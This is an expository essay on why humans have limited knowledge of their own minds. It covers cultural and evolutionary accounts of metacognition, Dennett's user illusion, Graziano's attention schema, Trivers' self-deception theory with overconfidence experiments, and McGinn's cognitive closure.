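Ordinary conversation makes similar demands, since a listener has to notice that she hasn't understood before she can ask "What do you mean?" *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* links explicit metacognition to the move from ape communication to human conversation, and suggests that it spread through some combination of genes and cultural learning. The link with communication fits the finding in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* that children were especially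 good at indicating their uncertainty when they had a partner to tell.

### Learning what a feeling means

Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, give culture a larger role. They accept that infants may inherit some unconscious monitoring, but propose that people learn explicit metacognition from others, much as they learn to read. A skilled typist, for example, slows down slightly after hitting the wrong key, whether or not she notices the mistake. Their proposal concerns her ability to notice the mistake and report it.

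On this account, children have to learn to distinguish feelings about their own thinking from other feelings. Adults still confuse them. In one experiment, flashing a disgusted face slightly changed how confident people were about an unrelated judgment. A coach who tells a nervous athlete that she is "keyed up" rather than unprepared is teaching her to separate excitement from doubt. Even peekaboo may help children learn these distinctions, because it pairs certainty and uncertainty with different words.

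People also have to learn what a feeling indicates. They tend to judge material familiar or true when it is easy to process. Experimenters have reversed this tendency by showing people false statements that were easy to process and true ones that were hard. People then began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. People also need a common scale to tell each other how confident they are. If "sure" means an 85 per cent chance of being right to one person and 75 per cent to another, they will combine their opinions badly.

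The reversal experiments are good evidence that learning shapes the meaning of these feelings, but weaker evidence that other people do the teaching. A child alone with her toys could discover that familiar things are easier to recognise. Heyes and colleagues also distinguish between the claim that people learn metacognition from others and a stronger claim about cultural selection, which they say has less evidence. The stronger claim is that the more useful ways of handling such feelings spread because more people copy them, even if nobody understands why they work.

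### Giving reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons for choosing a pair of stockings, but those reasons left out what had influenced their choice. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), offer an explanation of why people might give reasons so readily. They distinguish an inference, a process that produces a new belief, from an argument, which sets out premises and a conclusion. On this theory, people may know what they have concluded, but they are never aware of the inference itself. Someone who sees dark windows and concludes that the neighbours are away can offer "the lights are off" as an argument, but the argument need not follow the steps her brain took.

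According to Mercier and Sperber, reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments. Listeners need to guard against false information, so a speaker they don't already trust has to offer reasons they will accept. This would explain why people do poorly on standard logic problems but much better when the same problems come up in an argument. It would also explain why people look for support for what they already think, since this helps them persuade others even though it hinders the search for truth.

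The theory that reasoning evolved for persuading others has a consequence for self-knowledge. If people use this ability to explain their own choices, their explanations could be persuasive but wrong about the causes. Evidence that people reason better and more even-handedly alone than in debate would count against the theory. The theory also allows that reasoning may have begun as argument and later been co-opted for private reflection.

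### Humphrey's inner eye

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey agreed that people came to know their own minds because of social life, but he thought self-knowledge was an adaptation. Humphrey (1982), in *Consciousness*, imagined ancestors who were intelligent but had no view of their own mental states. They could predict behaviour only as a strict behaviourist would, for instance by noting that someone who hasn't eaten for five hours tends to look in the larder. Then some individuals appeared who could observe their own hunger leading them to the larder. When they saw someone else go there, they could suppose that person was hungry too. Humphrey wrote that by three or four million years ago, and perhaps much earlier, human ancestors were living in cooperative groups where this kind of insight would have been useful.

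Carruthers and Humphrey both start with the pressure to predict other people. Carruthers thinks selection built a system for reading others, which people then applied to themselves, whereas Humphrey thinks it built an "inner eye" for looking at oneself, and people then projected what they saw onto others. Humphrey's account resembles Goldman's simulation theory with an evolutionary history added. Carruthers said an inner channel lacked a benefit large enough to justify the resources it would need, and Humphrey's account supplies one.

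*The Uses of Consciousness* (Humphrey, 1987) explains why the inner eye shows so little of how the brain works. Knowing that a memory is stored as a change in certain molecules would not help anyone predict a rival's behaviour. Selection would therefore have favoured a simplified picture of the brain's activity, in terms such as fear and hope, that helped people to understand one another. On this view, people know their mental states but not the mechanisms behind them, because only knowledge of the states was socially useful.

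This explanation is attractive, but Humphrey's argument that consciousness must be useful because it evolved is weak, since evolution also produces by-products such as the whiteness of bones. Some evidence from childhood also counts against the explanation. *self ascriptions* (2015) cites findings that children understand other people's desires at about two but still fail to grasp their own past desires a year later. As with the sweets box, though, the children had to report a state they were no longer in, and Wellman's larger comparison of false-belief studies found no such gap between self and other. According to Korn Ferry's *I’ve Been Told I’m Serving The Devil*, Humphrey still thinks consciousness has a social role but now thinks its main purpose is more personal.

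| Proposal | What people re-used | Timescale | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner | The early stages of their own behaviour | Since speech began | Inner monitoring that selection favoured in animals without speech |
| Shea and colleagues | Unconscious signals of reliability | Human evolution, through genes, culture or both | An animal that learns to bet on the choices it is unsure of |
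| Heyes and colleagues | The same signals, with meanings learned from others | Generations of teaching, and each childhood | Equal skill in every culture, without instruction |
| Mercier and Sperber | Intuitive inference, applied to arguments | The evolution of human communication | Better reasoning alone than in debate |
| Humphrey | A new view of their own minds, projected onto others | Probably millions of years | Mindreading without self-knowledge |

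### Differences between cultures

If metacognition depends on what people teach each other, it should vary between societies. Heyes and colleagues cite findings that students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. But in *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* (2023), Chinese students were more confident than Israeli students or members of the Western public, and they also solved more of the problems.

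How well people's confidence tracks their accuracy matters more here than how confident they are. Researchers have since compared this in students in Beijing and London, matched for income and general intelligence. The groups did equally well on a perceptual task, but the Beijing students' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, and a second experiment gave the same result. The cultural account predicts differences of this kind, but students in the two cities differ in many ways, and the comparison does not show what anyone had taught them.

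Studies of children are harder to interpret. *Metacognition and mindreading in young children* compared Japanese and German four-year-olds. The Japanese children did worse at mindreading, but the groups did not differ in metacognition, and neither group showed a relation between the two abilities. These results count against a simple mindreading-first account, which predicts that the two abilities go together. They count less against the cultural account, because four-year-olds have had little schooling and differences in metacognition might emerge later.

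*Kenyan, Chinese and US children rely on different metacognitive strategies* (Buehler, Zeidler and colleagues, 2025) describes how 95 children aged six to ten built a track to match a model. Chinese children checked the model more than the others did, while Kenyan children did more to organise their workspace. These differences in how children manage a task may reflect local habits more than how well the children know their own minds.

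### Late language and twin studies

Deaf children with hearing parents sometimes have little access to any language for years, so studying them can separate the effects of language from those of age. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes studies in which these children were late to understand false beliefs, even on tests that used as few words as possible. Their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences such as "Anna thinks that it's raining" both predicted how well they did. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* (2020) reports that a brain region that responds to stories about mental states was less selective in twelve children who had first encountered American Sign Language up to seven years late than in native signers of their age.

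Homesigners are deaf people who grew up without an established language and communicate with gestures of their own. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that adult homesigners could work out what another person saw and understood that a photograph can show a scene that has since changed. But they did not understand that a person can hold a false belief, despite a lifetime of watching other people.

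Not every study finds that the age of first exposure matters. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) describes one in which the age when deaf young adults learned to sign did not predict their scores, though the test format may have affected the results.

All these studies tested how well people understand others. If Carruthers is right that people apply the same concepts to themselves, people without language should also have trouble recognising that their own beliefs were false. The homesigners are harder for Humphrey to explain, because over decades an inner eye should have shown them plenty of their own mistaken beliefs to project onto other people.

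Twin studies of mindreading give mixed results. *Nature, Nurture, and Individual Differences in Early Understanding of Mind* tested 119 pairs of three-year-old twins. Scores correlated at 0.66 between identical twins and 0.32 between fraternal twins, who share about half as much of their genetic variation. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between children that comes from genes:

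2 × (0.66 − 0.32) = 0.68

The researchers' own model gave an estimate of 67 per cent. But *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* lists estimates from larger studies of older children of only 15 per cent at age five and 12 per cent at age nine.

The low figures are consistent with a large role for experience, but they cannot establish that mindreading or self-knowledge is a cultural invention. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences, so a capacity that everyone inherits can have low heritability. For example, people inherit the tendency to grow ten fingers, but most differences in how many fingers adults have come from accidents. A high figure wouldn't refute the cultural account either, because, as Heyes and colleagues point out, some children may inherit a tendency to pay closer attention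 to other people and so learn more from them.

### Whether teaching can improve self-knowledge

A culturally learned skill can improve without any change in genes. If a teacher finds a better way to explain what doubt feels like, her pupils can use it at once and pass it on. An inherited by-product of another ability can improve only through genetic change. Selection might improve it over many generations, but only if the improvement helped people survive or reproduce and did not damage the other ability.

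Teaching does seem to help. Heyes and colleagues report that schoolchildren in the United States and Europe learned more from reading and mathematics lessons when teachers also taught them to set goals, question themselves and interpret feelings of difficulty. In another study, researchers randomly assigned people to learn either mindfulness meditation or nutrition, and the meditators became better at judging their own memories.

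Laboratory training has had a less certain effect. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019), one group received feedback over eight sessions on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while another received feedback only on accuracy. The first group's confidence became a better guide to their performance, including on a memory task they had not practised. But Martin Rouy and colleagues found no such improvement in a similar 2022 experiment that changed the rewards and instructions.

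Even reliable training effects would not show that the ability to describe one's own mind came from culture, since people can also train inherited abilities such as running. The mindreading-first account also allows for a good deal of improvement, because people can learn to interpret the same evidence better. But according to this account, teaching could not give them direct access to beliefs and decisions that never reach the mindreading system.

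Teaching can overcome this limit by supplying facts that nobody could find by looking inward. For example, some children preparing for multiple-choice tests learn to reread questions that seem easy, in case an obvious answer has misled them. The advice gives them a fact about how the mind works, that ease can produce false confidence, and they can use it without ever observing the process in themselves.

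## Why selection might leave a mind with a poor picture of itself

Teachers have to tell children that an easy question may have misled them, so people evidently did not evolve to know this. One possible reason is that knowing how their minds worked would not have changed what our ancestors did, so selection could not favour that knowledge. Another is that some mistaken beliefs about themselves helped people deceive others, so selection favoured those mistakes. These explanations need different evidence and account for different kinds of ignorance.

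### What a piece of knowledge is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better someone can expect to do if they learn it before they choose:

V = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Here s stands for the possible facts, p(s) for the probability of each, a for the available actions and u for the payoff. The first half of the formula is the average payoff for someone who learns the fact and then picks the best action. The second half is the average payoff of the best action picked without knowing the fact. The difference is zero whenever the same action is best whatever the fact is.

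Suppose a forager remembers burying nuts under a distant tree. Walking there yields 10 units of food if the memory is right and nothing if it is wrong, while searching nearby always yields 6. Half of such memories are right, so walking yields 5 on average and she should search nearby. If she could tell which memories were right, she would get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. Knowing this adds 2 units per decision, so selection could favour any signal of a memory's reliability that used less energy than that. Hampton's macaques, which tended to decline tests on pictures they had forgotten, seem to have had such a signal.

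Suppose the forager's brain stores places either as a separate record for each tree (type A) or as a single map (type B), and both types are right half the time. If she learned which type she had, walking would still be worth 5 and searching 6, so she would search nearby in either case and gain nothing from the knowledge. If the knowledge took even 0.1 units of food to maintain, a forager who had it would average 5.9 instead of 6, and selection would favor those without it. Even if it took no energy, selection would not remove mutations that damaged the wiring behind it. Humphrey's point that nobody could predict a rival by knowing the chemistry of memory is a special case of this argument.

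The result changes if the forager can repair her own memory. Suppose one repair makes a type A memory completely reliable, another does the same for type B, and the wrong repair erases the memory.

| Action | Payoff if type A | Payoff if type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search nearby | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Walk to the tree | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Make the type A repair, then walk | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Make the type B repair, then walk | 0 | 10 | 5 |

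A forager who doesn't know her type should still search nearby and get 6. One who knows it can make the right repair and get 10, so knowing her type, which was worth nothing before, is now worth 4. Human ancestors could not rewire their memories, but a machine that can modify itself might benefit from self-knowledge as this forager does.

Even then, repair does not always require understanding. Skin heals without the animal knowing how, and selection could in principle have produced a process that repaired memories automatically. A creature benefits from knowing the mechanism only when the right repair varies in ways that selection could not settle in advance, so the creature has to choose between repairs itself.

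The argument is less secure when people can work around a weakness they cannot repair. Suppose the forager's memory is right about 80 per cent of the places she saw by day and 20 per cent of those she saw at dusk. If she knew this, she could walk to the places she saw by day, for an average of 8, and search nearby instead of walking to the others, which would bring her overall average to 7. This modest mechanism knowledge would gain her 1 unit per decision without any rewiring. But she could also learn from her successes and failures which memories to trust, as a rat can learn when to opt out, without knowing why some are better. Understanding the cause would help only in situations too new or too rare for trial and error. So it is very plausible that knowing the chemistry of memory was useless, but much less plausible that knowing the circumstances in which memory fails was useless.

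### The user illusion

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people see their own minds much as they see a computer desktop. The folders and icons let them use the machine without knowing how it works. Nothing inside it resembles a folder, but dragging one still moves a file. Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, calls such a display a user illusion. The comparison adds to the value-of-information argument by suggesting that detail can make a task harder. Deleting a letter would take much longer if the user had to specify the location of every stored bit.

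A computer desktop has a user, but Dennett denies that the brain contains anyone to look at the display. He offers two substitutes for this user. One is the brain's own partly independent systems, which need a common format for exchanging results. This format would leave out most of what each system does internally. The other, which interests him more, is other people. He suggests that people's access to their own minds is simple because they have to make those minds intelligible to each other.

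Dennett illustrates this with Yélî Dnye, a language that about three thousand people speak on Rossel Island, near Papua New Guinea. It has ninety speech sounds and well over a thousand verb forms, and adults who marry into the community hardly ever learn it. The linguist Stephen Levinson thinks it stayed this difficult because the isolated islanders seldom had to make themselves understood to outsiders, which would have forced them to drop the hardest features. Dennett speculates that the need to explain themselves to others has been simplifying people's descriptions of their minds in the same way. If so, the inner life of a person who grew up alone would be even harder for others to understand than the islanders' speech. Nobody can run that test, and an analogy with one language is weak evidence, but the idea fits theories that self-description developed for cooperation.

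Dennett's examples of how little people can observe in themselves are more persuasive. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), he points out that philosophers from the ancient Greeks to Descartes could see but were baffled about how they did it. Some wondered whether the eye sent something out to the object. Scientists had to discover that the eyes move in rapid jumps and that people lack colour vision at the edge of view. Dennett's other example is the question "Have you ever eaten a live frog?" Most people immediately say no. They cannot have searched a list of everything they have never done, so Dennett supposes that they rely on the fact that they would remember such a meal and don't. But he reaches this explanation by reasoning about what must have happened, as he would about anyone else.

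People also sometimes cannot tell which of two events in their own minds caused the other. The philosopher Ned Block once took a test in which words appeared briefly to the left or right of a central point. Like most people, he processed language mainly in the left half of his brain, which receives what appears on the right. He said the words on the left had looked blurry. Dennett asked whether the blurriness had made them hard to read, or whether the difficulty of reading them had made them seem blurry. Block agreed that he could not tell by introspection.

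Thomas Nagel objected to Dennett's wider theory in The New York Review of Books in 2017. Nagel accepted that much more lies behind people's abilities than they can see from the inside. But he rejected Dennett's conclusion that they see only a digested version of neural activity. He argued that a person looking at a flag is directly aware of an experience of red, and that this experience is not an illusion. This is a serious objection to Dennett's account of consciousness, but not to his account of mechanism knowledge, on which the two philosophers agree.

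### A caricature of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes a more specific function for the simplified picture. *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (Graziano, 2022) starts from the principle that people can believe or say only what information in their brains represents. A man who insists that there is an apple in front of him must have information about an apple in his brain, even if he is hallucinating. By the same reasoning, if he also insists that he has an inner experience of the apple, his brain must contain information that describes experience.

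Graziano's next principle is that the brain's models are always simplified, because a rough model is quicker to compute and takes less energy. White light, for example, is a mixture of many wavelengths, but the visual system represents it as high brightness with very little colour. People who learn about the mixture still see plain white. If the brain's model of experience is equally rough, people will sincerely claim to have something that does not exist in quite the form they describe.

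According to Graziano's attention schema theory, people who describe their awareness are describing attention, the process by which the brain strengthens some signals and suppresses their competitors. Engineers have found that a controller works better if it contains a model of whatever it controls. The brain has such a model of the body, which helps it guide movement but does not include every muscle and tendon. Graziano and Webb (2015) propose that the brain also uses a simplified model of attention to help control attention. This model leaves out neurons and competing signals because control does not require those details. It represents attention as a power to take hold of things with the mind, and when people report what the model contains, they say that they have an intangible awareness. The same model could help them keep track of what others are attending to.

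Some evidence suggests that a model of this kind is useful. Andrew Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained an artificial network to play a catching game in which it had to steer a small window of attention. The network learned well when it had a simple representation of the state of its own attention, and poorly without one. This result supports the engineering principle, but does not show that human brains follow it or that a more detailed model would have been no better.

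A useful model can be incomplete without being false. The value-of-information argument explains why a model of attention would leave out neurons, but not why people should conclude that awareness has nothing physical about it. Explaining that requires the further assumption that the systems using the model treat whatever it omits as absent. Graziano's wording reflects the distinction between incomplete and false. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), he suggests calling consciousness a caricature because "illusion" makes people think that nothing is there. He compares it to a photograph of a house that has been copied until it is smudged. The house is real, but it is not three inches tall, as it is in the picture.

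### A self-model that people take for themselves

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger tries to explain why people don't notice that they are working from a self-model, the brain's representation of the whole organism, including its current sensations, emotions and thoughts. Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, argues that people take the content of this model for a self because they cannot recognise it as a model. He calls this property transparency, which is unrelated to Evans's transparency of belief. People see through a transparent model as they would through a clean window, because they cannot direct attention to the earlier stages of processing that produced it. This leaves a gap in self-knowledge that comes from the way the system is built, which Metzinger calls an "inbuilt blind spot".

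Metzinger's clearest example is the phantom limb. *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* (Metzinger, 2008) describes a patient called Philip, who had lost his left arm but still felt it, frozen in an awkward position. The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran had him put his right arm into a box with an upright mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the left arm should have been, and asked him to move both arms together. Philip then felt the missing arm move. He knew all along that he had no left arm, but what he felt depended on his brain's model of his body, and seeing a moving hand was enough to change that model.

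Metzinger describes the self-model as a weapon in a "cognitive arms race". It helped animals to control their bodies as a whole, and later made it easier to take another's point of view and to cooperate. These benefits explain why a mind would have a self-model, but not why it would be unable to recognise it as a model. One possible reason is that recognising it would rarely have been useful. In someone with both arms, the modelled arm and the real arm are nearly always in the same place, so knowing that one is a model would not change how the person moves. That knowledge would have helped amputees, but there can never have been enough of them for selection to produce it. This seems a better explanation than any advantage in being deceived, because it requires only that the knowledge was rarely useful.

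### Why self-knowledge seems direct

Carruthers thinks people know their own thoughts by interpreting evidence, so he has to explain a different illusion, which is that people feel they know their thoughts immediately. He also has to explain why most philosophers have agreed with them. He proposes that mindreading relies on a simplified theory of minds that includes two rules of thumb: if a person thinks they are in a mental state, they are in it, and if they think they are not in it, they are not.

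These rules save work. When a friend says that she wants to go home, a listener may need to consider whether she is sincere. Considering whether she has misread her own wishes would take more time and seldom change what he did next, because she has more evidence about them than he does and is usually right. Selection would therefore have favoured a system that skipped this step. When people apply the same system to themselves, they cannot easily represent a gap between believing that they want to go home and wanting to. Their self-knowledge then seems direct, however much interpretation went into it. This would also explain why people who confabulate feel as sure as people who are right.

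The rules cannot be absolute, because people sometimes tell each other "You're angry and you don't know it." Carruthers can treat them as defaults that a listener can override on reflection. He also thinks that people in many cultures and periods have believed the mind to be open to itself, as they would if the belief were innate. Some Buddhist theories of mind analyse self-knowledge as interpretation, but philosophers can reject an intuition they share with everyone else, so these theories do not show that the intuition is limited to certain cultures.

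Carruthers has shown how people could feel that they have direct access to their thoughts without having it. People who did have direct access would feel the same way, so the feeling favours neither side. His explanation therefore removes one reason to believe in introspection but doesn't give us a reason to reject it.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

On all these accounts, selection left people ignorant of themselves because self-knowledge was not useful enough to justify the resources it needed. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers went further and proposed that selection should sometimes favour keeping a fact out of consciousness. Animals gain by deceiving one another, so they also gain by detecting deception. A liar who knows the truth may reveal it by hesitating or looking nervous, which he could avoid by hiding the truth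 from himself.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed the idea into a full theory. They added that people who believe their own story are spared the mental effort of lying, and that others may punish them less if the story is found to be false, because an honest mistake is easier to forgive than a lie. The theory also covers people's general tendency to overrate themselves, since the unearned confidence they show may win them allies and partners.

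Steven Pinker thought that the theory was powerful but that its supporters applied it too widely. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), he argues that real self-deception takes two representations, an accurate one that the person sets aside and an inaccurate one that they act on, so someone who is merely wrong has not deceived themselves. He also denies that false beliefs are a good way to motivate oneself. A timid climber might attempt only routes she is 95 per cent sure of. She could become bolder by overestimating her chances, but she would do better to accept routes at 90 per cent and keep estimating correctly, because she would still know which ones to avoid. Overestimating her chances would be better than lowering her threshold only if someone else were judging her confidence.

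### Experiments on overconfidence

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether the prospect of persuading others makes people overrate themselves. They gave 288 participants in Munich a ten-minute intelligence test of fifteen visual puzzles and put them into anonymous groups of four. They then told half the participants, the "contestants", that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in brief meetings that they had done well on the test. The other half, who would become the employers, did not yet know about this. Everyone then estimated the probability that they had scored in the top two of their group. A payment rule made truthful answers the most profitable, and the instructions stressed that no other participant would see the answer.

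Since two people in every group of four are in the top two, accurate answers would average 50 per cent. The controls averaged 57.8 per cent and the contestants 62.0 per cent. The 4.2-point difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it lost significance if the researchers left out one control who had put their own chances at 5 per cent. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, of 60.8 against 54.4 per cent (p = 0.006). The researchers' tests found no sign that people inflated their beliefs to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy looking forward to a good result or to seem consistent to the experimenter.

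They also tested whether confidence helped contestants persuade employers. Comparing confident contestants with hesitant ones would not have shown this, because the confident ones may also have been more able or more charming. So before the meetings, each contestant saw a ball drawn from a virtual urn. For those in the top two, 15 of the 20 balls were black and 5 were red, and for the rest the numbers were reversed. The colour was therefore a useful clue, but about a quarter of contestants could expect to see the wrong one by chance. Each contestant then sat opposite an employer and said one sentence, giving the probability that he or she was in the top two. Employers had a few seconds to study the speaker's face and posture, and earned money for judging correctly.

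Among the 96 contestants in the main version of this stage, each percentage point of private confidence that came from a lucky or unlucky ball raised the employers' estimates by about 0.32 points. Most of the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the number the contestant had stated, so the employers also seem to have judged confidence from the contestants' manner, as Trivers's theory requires.

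Multiplying the two results roughly estimates the benefit. If the prospect of persuading someone raises a contestant's confidence by 4.2 points, and each point of confidence raises an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, self-deception raises that estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. That could decide a close contest, but it would seldom be enough for a poor candidate to win.

In the remaining sessions, employers first read a three-minute lesson on spotting lies. Their estimates then followed the contestants' actual performance and showed no sign of rising with the contestants' confidence. The researchers drew no conclusion from this because, by chance, very few contestants in these sessions drew a misleading ball, so they could hardly separate confidence from ability. If the result held up, it would count against the theory, which implies that sincere confidence should matter most when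 listeners are good at catching liars.

Later work has supported the main links. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to have to persuade others. When these people could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random. They found that debaters came to believe more strongly in the side they had drawn. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, and the debaters were misjudging the world rather than themselves.

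Other results suggest that wanting to look good produces only part of people's overconfidence. Jennifer Logg, Uriel Haran and Don Moore (2018) found that it inflated people's judgments of how they compared with others mainly when the standard was vague. Defining the trait clearly reduced or removed the effect. This is consistent with the Munich results, in which the effect was small.

### What a wrong picture costs

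A false belief about oneself affects plans as well as audiences. A man who thinks he can jump further than he can may impress his companions, and he may also fall into a ditch. If he overestimates his reach by five centimetres, he will rarely meet a ditch of exactly the width that catches him out. If he overestimates it by a metre, he will meet many, and he will miss the far bank of some by a long way. Both the number of bad decisions and the damage from each grow with the error, so for small errors the cost rises roughly with its square. Suppose that the social benefit simply rises in proportion:

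net gain = be − ½ce²

Here e is the size of the error, b is the benefit each unit of error brings from an audience, and c measures how badly error disrupts planning. The net gain is greatest when e = b/c. Selection would then favour modest overconfidence where people are watching and mistakes do little harm to planning. Where no one else's opinion matters, b is zero, so the best size of error is also zero.

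Mistakes cost participants in the Munich experiment very little. The prize for an accurate answer was €3, and the payment rule meant that an error of e cost ½ × 3 × e² euros on average. For someone already as overconfident as the average member of the control group, another 4.2 points of confidence would have reduced the expected winnings by about one cent, while €15 depended on persuading an employer. Few of our ancestors' self-assessments can have been of so little consequence.

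The employers also never had to work with the people they had rated. In a small group, companions soon find out who can hunt. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2019) had people assess potential collaborators, some overconfident and some cautious, and then revealed how well each had performed. The overconfident made a better first impression. After the reveal, those who had expressed their confidence in words fared worse than the cautious, but those who had shown it only in their manner still fared better. So exposure can cancel the benefit of self-deception, though perhaps not for people who never make a claim specific enough to be proved wrong.

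None of these experiments can show that self-deception is an adaptation. German students may have learned from interviews and examinations that confidence helps, and learned to feel it when they need it. Observing one group of young adults cannot distinguish such learning from selection over many generations. It would help to know whether people with no experience of such contests show the same effect, and whether its details are better suited to fooling a suspicious audience than general optimism would be. The evidence so far supports the claim that overconfidence can be socially useful, but leaves open whether selection produced it for that reason.

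### Which ignorance each argument explains

In the experiments on self-deception, participants overrated how well they had done on a test, but nobody asked them how they had solved the puzzles. People choosing an ally care whether he is clever, not how his brain recognises patterns. Trivers's argument therefore doesn't explain why people are ignorant of most of their own mental mechanisms.

Motives are an exception, because other people care a lot about why someone acts. A man who helps a rich neighbour in the hope of a favour has an incentive to believe that he does it out of kindness. If he believes it, he is wrong about what produces his own behaviour, and self-deception could explain this failure of mechanism knowledge. On Carruthers's account, however, he has to infer his motives, and he could be too ready to accept the flattering interpretation without hiding the truth from himself.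 That would be a biased inference rather than self-deception in Pinker's sense.

| What people fail to know | Could uselessness explain it? | Could useful error explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| How their brains recognise a face | Yes | No, because no audience cares |
| That their sense of their own body comes from a model | Yes, except after injuries such as amputation | No |
| How able they really are | No, because plans depend on it | Yes, if confidence persuades |
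| That they acted from a selfish motive | Only in part, since knowing it would help them predict themselves | Yes |
| That they will forget much of what they learn | Only if trial and error served almost as well | No |

The last row is hard for both arguments to explain. People who overlook how long they will have to remember something, as Koriat and Bjork's participants did, could use better knowledge of their own forgetting to decide, for instance, how long to study, and they could do so without rewiring their brains. The mistake also doesn't make them look better to others. Perhaps the right variation never arose for selection to work on, or perhaps experience usually corrected the error before it did much harm. Some self-knowledge may also be out of reach for any mind, however useful it would be.

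## Whether any mind can understand itself completely

Natural selection never favoured knowledge of electrons, because knowing about them didn't help our ancestors have more children. Physicists learned about electrons anyway. So even if selection did little to favour an understanding of our own minds, it doesn't follow that we can't acquire one.

Several philosophers have nevertheless argued that the human brain's origins limit what it can understand. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, trace the worry back to Darwin, who wondered in 1881 whether anyone should trust the convictions of a mind descended from those of lower animals. Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn have since argued that some truths will always be beyond us. On this view, brains evolved to solve problems in our ancestors' immediate surroundings, so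 we should not expect them to uncover the deepest facts about the universe.

The fact that people weren't selected for an ability doesn't generally show that they lack it. Our ancestors had no use for reading, quantum theory or the mathematics of infinite sets, yet people developed all three by combining abilities that had evolved for other purposes and adding notation, instruments and teaching. The absence of selection can explain why some knowledge doesn't come naturally, but whether people can work it out depends on what their existing abilities can be made to do. Anyone who thinks the mind is an exception has to explain why.

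### Facts closed to human concepts

The best-known attempt to explain this is McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), which calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never give it a concept of that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. A mind can still recognise a problem that it is unable to solve. McGinn imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It might notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated, and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules.

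McGinn thinks people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and considers two ways of finding that property. Introspection shows people their experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. The senses show the brain as an object in space, with a shape, a colour and moving parts, and McGinn cannot imagine any spatial property that would help people understand how the brain produces consciousness.

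McGinn doubts that scientists could infer the property that explains consciousness, even though they often infer things they cannot perceive. People arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of objects they could see, but smaller versions of what they see in the brain would explain consciousness no better. He argues that inference that doesn't rely on such analogies would also fail. To explain physical observations, scientists need only properties that bear on those observations, so they would never have a reason to introduce the one that explains consciousness.

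McGinn's argument is weakest where he considers the two sources of evidence separately. Researchers can combine them, for instance by comparing the brain activity of sleepers who report a dream on waking with that of sleepers who report nothing. Explaining the combined evidence might require a concept that neither source would require alone. McGinn could reasonably reply that people would still have to get this concept from somewhere, but that doesn't prove they can't.

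Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn confuses two kinds of closure. People are representationally closed to a property if they could never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively. Psychological closure doesn't imply representational closure. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but people can work out that it has 2⁴ = 16 corners. Likewise, people might produce a true theory of consciousness and still find it baffling.

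This is a good answer to McGinn's claim that nothing we could imagine seeing in the brain would satisfy us, but not to his argument about inference, which concerns whether people could form the right concept at all.

History gives some reason for optimism. John Locke thought that our ideas of matter were so closely tied to perception that we could never discover what solidity ultimately was. Physicists now explain it by the behaviour of electrons, and McGinn accepts that Locke seems to have been wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the closure thesis fits badly with intellectual history and expresses an intuition rather than an argument. The second objection is too harsh, since McGinn does give an argument, but its main premises are about what he finds impossible to imagine.

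Even if McGinn is right, his argument does not rule out most knowledge of the mind's mechanisms, such as how people recognise faces or why they forget. He thinks people are good at explaining actions by beliefs and desires, and have some ability to develop theories of language. He also distinguishes relative closure, which affects only some kinds of mind, from absolute closure, which affects every possible mind. A mind that formed all its concepts the way people form mathematical ones, without relying on perception or introspection, might find the problem of consciousness easy. McGinn leaves open whether such a mind is possible.

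### Too weak, or logically barred

In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, Fodor wrote that, on McGinn's view, either we aren't smart enough for the problem or we're smart in the wrong way. McGinn thinks we're smart in the wrong way, and that larger frontal lobes would not help.

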